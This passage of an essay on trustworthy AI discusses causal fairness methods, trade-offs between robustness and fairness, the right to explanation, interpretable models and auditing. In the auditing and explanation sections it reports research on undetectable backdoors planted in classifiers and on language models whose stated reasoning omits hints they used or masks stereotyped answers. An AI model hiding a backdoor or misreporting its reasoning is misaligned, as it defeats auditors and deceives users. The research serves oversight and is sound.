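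- The hospital affects readmission through its policies, which is a real effect.
- The hospital also leaves traces in medical images. These don't affect readmission, but a model can use them as a shortcut.

Binkyte and colleagues compared five methods. An ordinary model used age, laboratory results, insurance and the image traces. A second model used the same data with random noise added for privacy, which reduced its accuracy, but an attacker could still infer people's insurance from other information. A third model had a penalty for differences between age groups. Because the penalty doesn't treat laboratory results and insurance differently, it weakened the influence of both, making the model less accurate but no more robust.

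The causal model used only laboratory results and the hospital, and did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. The fifth method used partial causal knowledge, applying worst-group training to data from several simulated hospitals, along with copies of patient records in which only the insurance had been changed. It came second overall, but did better than the causal model at a hospital that was not in either one's training data.

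The simulation illustrates the idea clearly but is weak evidence that it works in practice. Binkyte and colleagues generated all the data from one causal model and gave the causal method the correct diagram of that model, so the method could hardly fail. They measured fairness by how much a prediction changes with insurance, and a model that never receives this information gets a perfect score by definition. The partial method also trained on four additional simulated hospitals. They describe the simulation as a proof of concept and leave the generality of the results to future work.

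In practice, hardly anyone has a complete and correct causal diagram. Experts disagree, and data alone often can't settle which diagram is right. A wrong diagram can make a model ignore something it should use. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they find the partial method's success promising. But that method relies on varied environments, and if all the hospitals in the training data share the same misleading pattern, it may learn the pattern anyway. In Schrouff and colleagues' medical studies, almost everything differed between sites, which suggests that stable causes may also be hard to find.

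Even with a correct causal diagram, people have to decide which influences are fair. Binkyte and colleagues decided that laboratory results were a legitimate influence and insurance was not. Someone could object that poor laboratory results may be due to years of worse access to care. Causal analysis makes this disagreement precise by letting people debate a specific arrow in the diagram rather than fairness in general.

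Their explanation works well when a model relies on a shortcut such as the image traces. It fits the example of the easy and hard classes less well, because there is no misleading pattern to remove. Better causal knowledge would not change the fact that the classes overlap and one cut-off has to serve both.

### Settling the conflicts that remain

Binkyte and colleagues want researchers to treat trustworthy AI as an optimisation over several goals, with benchmarks that measure the goals together. Rivas and Frank's results show what this can achieve. They combined adversarial training with a limit on the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities of a high income. Under their strongest attack, the neural network performed as follows:

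| Training | Balanced accuracy | Gap in predicted high incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.8% | 24.2 points |
| Adversarial | 74.2% | 18.9 points |
| Adversarial, limit of about 16 points | 73.1% | 14.8 points |
| Adversarial, limit of about 12 points | 71.1% | 9.6 points |
| Adversarial, limit of about 7 points | 67.0% | 2.9 points |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for high earners and the accuracy for everyone else. If attacks are a serious concern, ordinary training is the worst choice by both measures, so engineers can rule it out without an ethical debate. Among the other four, each gain in parity lowers accuracy, and engineers can't calculate which combination is best until someone decides how many points of accuracy a point of parity is worth.

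The list of options itself depends on which fairness criterion was chosen first. With the 12-point limit, the model's true positive rate for high incomes was 9.8 points higher for women than for men, whereas before the limit it had been higher for men by about the same amount. The limit therefore halved the demographic parity gap but brought little improvement in equal opportunity.

Setting a minimum level for each property avoids the need for an exchange rate between them. Shah and colleagues suggest that a model should pass an audit only if its worst class reaches a set level of robustness. With a minimum balanced accuracy of 70% and a maximum gap of 10 points, only the 12-point limit in the table would qualify. With a maximum gap of 5 points, none of the limits would, and the organisation would have to improve the system, abandon it or openly argue for a lower standard. This is an advantage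 over using an overall score, which would let high accuracy make up for any amount of unfairness. But minimum levels don't help to choose between systems that all pass, and somebody still has to set them.

Nanda and colleagues think practitioners should work out repairs with the people who have a stake in each system. Some evidence suggests that ordinary people can make such judgments. In two citizens' juries in England, whose results Sabine van der Veer and colleagues published in 2021, members of the public heard from experts and then weighed the accuracy of AI systems against how well their decisions could be explained. The jurors mostly preferred accuracy in health care, but gave explanations at least as much weight in recruitment and criminal justice. Juries could consider robustness and fairness in the same way, especially if they saw concrete options like those in the table. But juries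 are slow and expensive, and a few dozen people can't speak for everyone a system affects.

These approaches suit different parts of the problem. Engineers should find the options and discard any that are worse than another in every respect. Legislators and regulators should set minimum levels where failure would endanger people or violate their rights, since a company has an interest in setting them low. The organisation that uses the system can often choose among the remaining options, provided it records its reasons. Public deliberation is most worthwhile when people can't avoid the system, as with welfare or policing, because they have no other way to reject a trade-off someone else has made.

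## Do robustness and fairness depend on transparency?

Transparency means that the people who use a system, check it or are affected by it can get information about the system and its outputs. Explainability is narrower and means that someone can say how or why the system produced a given output. A lender can publish its training data and error rates and still use a model whose individual decisions nobody can explain.

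The claim that trustworthy AI depends on transparency may mean any of three things. One is that a decision is unfair if the person affected can't find out the reasons for it, which makes transparency part of fairness. Another is that nobody can tell whether an opaque system is robust or fair, although it could be both without anyone being able to prove it. The third is that openness improves systems, for instance because explanations help people catch mistakes. An ethical argument could establish that transparency is part of fairness, but only experiments can show that it improves systems.

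### Reasons as part of fair treatment

The European Commission's Expert Group counts the ability to contest decisions as part of fairness. According to its guidelines, people can contest a decision only if they can identify who is accountable for it and if the decision process is explicable. The group accepts that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output, and in those cases it asks for other measures, such as records that let someone trace and audit what happened.

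Kate Vredenburgh develops a fuller argument in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a complex, proprietary model that scored teachers, and used the scores to help decide whom to fire. Teachers could find nobody to explain why their colleagues had been fired. Vredenburgh thinks this harmed an interest she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to plan around an institution's rules, contest its mistakes and have a say in the rules. This interest matters most where people can't avoid the institution and others in it have power over them.

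Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that it isn't enough for auditors to look for unfairness on everyone's behalf. Behm applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. All the applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red". Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a father who could do this. Someone who learns that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score may not know what the employer thought the score showed, so she can't object that it is a poor measure of trustworthiness.

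Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people a high-level description of the rules and the reasons for them, with free expert help if necessary. She doesn't ask for an account of the model's inner workings. Her example is an Australian scheme that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the scheme would count A$1,000 in every fortnight and wrongly flag the person for claiming too much while out of work, a mistake that anyone who knows the rule can see.

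Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output, and Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make decisions about them. Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer to explain what role the system played in the decision and what the decision's main elements were. This right covers most Annex III systems, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

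The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice applied this right in a case where a phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn which procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to their data. An explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula would not.

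### Justified decisions instead of explained ones

Several critics think decision-makers owe people a justification. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, compare the reviewer of an AI decision to an appeal judge, who asks whether the reasons in a judgment are good, not what really moved the trial judge. A patient low on the waiting list for a kidney wants to know whether the order reflects need and the chance of a successful transplant, and whether race played any part. A list of the model's most influential variables would not answer those questions. Gillis and Simons, in *Explanation < Justification*, likewise argue that the kind of explanation required should depend on who has to justify what to whom.

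Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that people have a right to an explanation in most cases. They argue that the usual versions of this right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people need. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a lender rejects an applicant for lacking a long loan history, it matters whether loan history shows responsible borrowing or just family wealth. An opaque system has no reasons of its own to report, and the company behind it may keep its reasons secret, but regulators can still see whether the lender consistently favours the rich.

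The two sides are closer than they seem, because a rule together with the reasons for it is already a justification. They differ mainly on whether one can justify a decision without knowing what the model does. Babic and colleagues imagine an otherwise fair organ-allocation algorithm that gives lower priority to patients who drive red sports cars, to show that understanding an algorithm doesn't guarantee trust in it. The example also shows that a hospital could sincerely justify its list by need and expected survival, and be wrong about its algorithm until someone discovered the rule about cars.

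Outcome statistics also miss errors in individual cases. In 2016 a New York parole board denied Glenn Rodríguez parole after his COMPAS score relied on a wrong answer to one question. He spotted the error but couldn't show how much it had mattered, because the weights were a trade secret. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare to justify a right to explanation. They underestimate how hard it is to count errors that nobody can notice. Beyond good overall results, a reasonable minimum would be to tell people the rule, the reasons for it and the facts about them used in the decision, and to let them correct those facts. This doesn't require a full account of the mechanism.

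### Good test results as grounds for reliance

According to NIST, a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but it is hard to determine whether an opaque system has these qualities, especially over time.

The opposing view is that good performance in proper tests is enough. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine often relies on treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands. According to Buijsman's (2026) summary of the argument in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, hospitals that choose a less accurate system because they can explain it will leave some diseases undiagnosed. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol, which people trust because of clinical trials and regulators.

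Juan Durán and Nico Formanek give this view a philosophical basis in *Grounds for trust* (2019), which concerns computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to check. They start from Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If a good espresso came from a reliable machine, rather than by luck from an unreliable one, the next espresso is more likely to be good too. A simulation can count as reliable on the basis of tests against measurements, agreement between different models, a record of past successes and expert knowledge.

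*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and warns that accuracy alone is not enough. Durán's example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to distinguish convicted or wanted criminals from other people by their faces. Given one photograph of each kind, it ranked the two correctly about 95% of the time. Durán still considers it unreliable, because nobody has good grounds for inferring criminality from a face, and he doubts that transparency would have helped. It probably did help in this case, because one of the features known to separate the two sets of photographs was the curve of the mouth. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West argued that people smile more in the kind of photograph Wu and Zhang had collected for non-criminals, so the network may simply have detected smiles.

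Distribution shift exposes a weakness in the theory, because situations that seem similar to people may not be similar for a model. According to *Grounds for trust*, a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, all things being equal. But the tumour detector in the WILDS benchmark was much less accurate at a new hospital, which most people would have called a similar situation. Similarity for a model depends on what the model relies on, and its test score doesn't show that.

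Rich Caruana and colleagues described a well-known example in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a system that produced readable rules from the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Suppose 5% of them die with that care and 25% would die without it. A model that predicts 5% will be accurate for past patients but badly wrong once a hospital uses it to send such patients home. The researchers decided against the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern, along with others they couldn't see.

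The hospital could have tested the network without looking inside it, as a defender of the reliability view could point out, by submitting the same patient's data with and without asthma and comparing the predictions. But this would have worked only if somebody had thought of asthma. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, there are 100 single changes to try for each patient and 4,950 pairs of changes. People can see the asthma rule in a readable model even if they aren't looking for it. Durán's theory relies on expert knowledge, and a lung specialist can apply that knowledge only after learning how the model uses asthma.

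The reliability view is therefore most convincing where conditions stay close to those of the tests, or where someone keeps checking the results. Both are largely true of paracetamol, since people's bodies change slowly and doctors have reported its side effects for decades. When a hospital installs a new scanner, however, the model is used in conditions that differ from those of its tests, and no one is checking its results under the new conditions unless the hospital tests it again.

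### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. A separate explanation can't be completely faithful to a complex model, because it would then have to be the model. An explanation that matches the model's output for 90% of people is wrong about the other 10%, and those people can't tell that they are among them. Her best-known example is a model with three rules that predicts a new arrest for:

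- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

On the Broward County data, it is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses a questionnaire with more than 100 questions. Buijsman also notes that studies have found no clear general trade-off between accuracy and explainability. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"*, a paper on explainable AI and justice, supports readable models for high-stakes decisions based on structured data, but argues that they are not enough without procedures for contesting the results.

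Anyone can see that the three rules treat young men differently from young women and can argue about whether that is fair. But nobody can tell from the rules alone how often they wrongly flag Black and white defendants, since this depends on who gets arrested. Even a fully readable model therefore has to be tested on data. Rudin's proposal is also harder to apply to images and text, because simple models that perform well on them may not exist, as Babic and colleagues point out.

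### What outside auditors can establish

Most outside auditors do not see a model's internals or its training data. How much this matters depends on the property they want to check. For group fairness, records of decisions and outcomes are usually more useful than the model itself. ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with arrest records without seeing the formula. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the US health algorithm because they had patients' records and knew that the algorithm predicted cost. They would have learned much less from its parameters.

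For robustness, access to the model matters more. If a linear model has 100 inputs, an auditor who can submit cases and see the scores needs only 101 queries to work out every weight, and can then calculate the worst change to the inputs exactly. This generally isn't possible with neural networks. Without the weights, auditors need many queries to estimate the slopes that the best attacks follow, so a failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness. Partly for this reason, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit.

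| What auditors can access | What they can find out | What they still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to their own test cases | Whether a changed name alters a decision; examples of failure | Error rates among real applicants; resistance to the worst attack |
| Real decisions and outcomes | Selection rates and many error rates by group | Errors about people whose outcome nobody recorded, such as rejected applicants |
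| Training data and labels | Missing groups, doubtful labels | What the model learned from them |
| The model's weights | Results of much stronger attacks; proofs for some models | Whether people use the system fairly |

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest supplier can hide a backdoor in a classifier. Anyone who knows the secret key can then change any decision by slightly altering the input. An auditor who can only query the model, and doesn't have the key, can't feasibly find a single input on which it differs from an honestly trained one. The auditor could therefore certify a model as robust even though every input has an adversarial example. For some types of model, an auditor couldn't detect the backdoor even by inspecting the weights, so a regulator would have to supervise the training. The theorem concerns sabotage,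 which is presumably rare, and we can infer little from it about how well audits work on an honest supplier's model.

Auditors also have to make sure that the model they test is the one in use. Suppliers could help by registering a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, which would change if anyone altered them. Someone would still need enough access to the running system to check its weights against the fingerprint.

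### Do explanations make decisions fairer?

Luca Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles for *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2024) and identified seven typical claims about how explanations help fairness. They found many of the claims vague, poorly grounded in ethics or beyond what current methods can do. They recommend specifying which kind of fairness each explanation is meant to serve.

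Rewording an explanation can change how fair a model seems without changing its decisions. In 2019, Jonathan Dodge and colleagues showed 160 online workers predictions of reoffending with different styles of explanation, and found that the style affected how fair the workers thought a model was.

In a 2024 study by Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues, participants guessed people's occupations from short biographies, with suggestions from an AI system. Explanations that highlighted words associated with gender led participants to reject more of the suggestions that matched gender stereotypes. Explanations that highlighted words relevant to the job led them to accept more of these suggestions, including wrong ones. Neither kind of explanation helped participants tell right suggestions from wrong ones. An employer could therefore make the same biased tool seem fairer by choosing a different explanation.

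In a study of loan decisions published the same year, Navita Goyal and colleagues found that explanations helped people notice when a model used a protected attribute directly, but not when it used a stand-in for one. With either type of bias, explanations tended to make people agree with the biased predictions more often. Telling participants about the link between the stand-in and the protected attribute helped them recognise the unfairness and make fairer decisions. Telling people about a known bias may therefore be more useful than giving them an automatically generated explanation.

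A readable model doesn't necessarily help its users catch its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw a simple model's workings could predict its output better, but they were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

Buijsman nevertheless thinks that people who care only about outcomes should want explanations, because accurate systems often don't improve their users' decisions. In one experiment he cites, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with a system that was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with the system, they usually kept their own answer. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates, and those with an 85% accurate assistant did worse than those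 with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

These results show that accuracy doesn't guarantee good outcomes, but they don't show that explanations would help. When Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in 2024, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and explanations made no significant difference. Buijsman admits that current explanations are mostly inadequate. He suggests giving AI a role in which people can explain the final decision without referring to its output. For example, a recruiter could use a model to find relevant passages in a long application and then assess them herself.

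The evidence is more encouraging when developers use information about a model's internals to repair it. In their 2025 work on hiring prompts, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks also looked for patterns of activity inside the language models that were associated with race and gender. When they neutralised these patterns, differences in interview rates fell from as much as 12 percentage points to below 2.5, with little loss of ability. The method required access to the models' internals but not a complete explanation of any decision.

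### When explanations mislead

Many explanation tools approximate a complex model with a simple one that is accurate only near a particular case. LIME, a widely used example, fits a linear model around a single person's data. Suppose a lender's model lowers its estimate of default risk by one percentage point for every €1,000 of income up to €30,000, and ignores income above that. An applicant who earns €25,000 learns from the explanation that each additional €1,000 lowers her risk by one point. This is correct for small changes, but if she uses it to plan for a €10,000 increase, her estimated risk will fall by five points instead of the ten she expects.

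Other explanations are less stable. Santa Clara University's *Beyond explainability* reports that changes to an image too small to see can alter the heat maps meant to show which parts of it a model used, and that users can become more likely to trust an output when given an explanation they don't understand. Explanations therefore need their own robustness tests. If two almost identical applicants get the same decision but very different explanations, at least one of them may be misled about what to change.

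Language models can explain themselves fluently, which makes errors harder to notice. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that models could give answers that followed social stereotypes while citing other reasons. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and checked whether models that used the hints mentioned them in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A hiring model's statement that it considered only experience is therefore weak evidence that it ignored sex. A more direct test is to change the applicant's sex and compare the decisions.

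### Gaming and oversimplified rules

Openness about a system can also help people game it. If a university ranking counts sports facilities as a sign of student welfare, universities may build gyms without making students any better off. Vredenburgh proposes telling people what causes the desired outcome, so that they respond by improving that outcome. This works only if the institution running the system knows the causes, and many machine-learning models are built from correlations alone.

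Disclosing a model's weights poses a more direct risk to robustness, because the weights are as useful to an attacker as to an auditor. Keeping them secret offers only limited protection, since attacks developed on one model often work on another. A reasonable compromise is to give auditors confidential access to the weights and publish the rules, the test results and the known weaknesses in general terms.

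Simplifying a model can also harm disadvantaged groups, as Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019). Suppose an employer wants to hire 80 people from two groups of 100. In group A, 60 applicants have a degree, and in group B, 20 do. Graduates succeed in the job 60% of the time. Of the non-graduates, 30% have long experience and succeed 80% of the time, while the rest succeed 20% of the time, for an average of 38%. An employer who looks only at degrees hires all 80 graduates, including 20 from group B, and 48 of the 80 succeed.

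If the employer also considers experience, it can first hire the 36 experienced non-graduates, 24 of them from group B, and then fill the other 44 places with graduates chosen at random. About 55 of the 80 hires should succeed, and about 35 should come from group B. The simple rule was worse for both the employer and the disadvantaged group because it treated the strongest non-graduates like the weakest.

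Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, under their assumptions, for any such simplification there is a more complex rule that can improve on it in both respects. They also show that simplification can create an incentive to stereotype. If experienced people are rarer among group B's non-graduates than among group A's, an employer who can't see experience will predict better by marking down applicants from group B. The theorem doesn't show that a given neural network is fairer than a given simple rule, and the better rule in the example is still easy to read. The theorem does give a reason not to discard relevant information for the sake of simplicity, which is compatible with most of what Rudin recommends.

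### Why robust models can be easier to interpret

For image models, robustness and transparency can support each other. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, who proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict, also examined the gradients of image classifiers, which measure how the loss changes when each pixel changes slightly. A picture of these gradients looks mostly like noise for an ordinary network, but for an adversarially trained one it tends to trace features that people recognise, such as the outline of a bird. This is probably because adversarial training makes the network rely less on faint patterns that people can't see. Conversely, Roy Ganz and colleagues found in 2023 that training networks to have gradients that make sense to people made the networks more robust.

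A recognisable outline shows only which parts of an image the model is sensitive to, so it can't establish that a decision is fair. A network that judges job applicants by their faces might have very clear gradients. For an ordinary network, the noisy picture may be the more accurate explanation, because the network relies on patterns that mean nothing to people.
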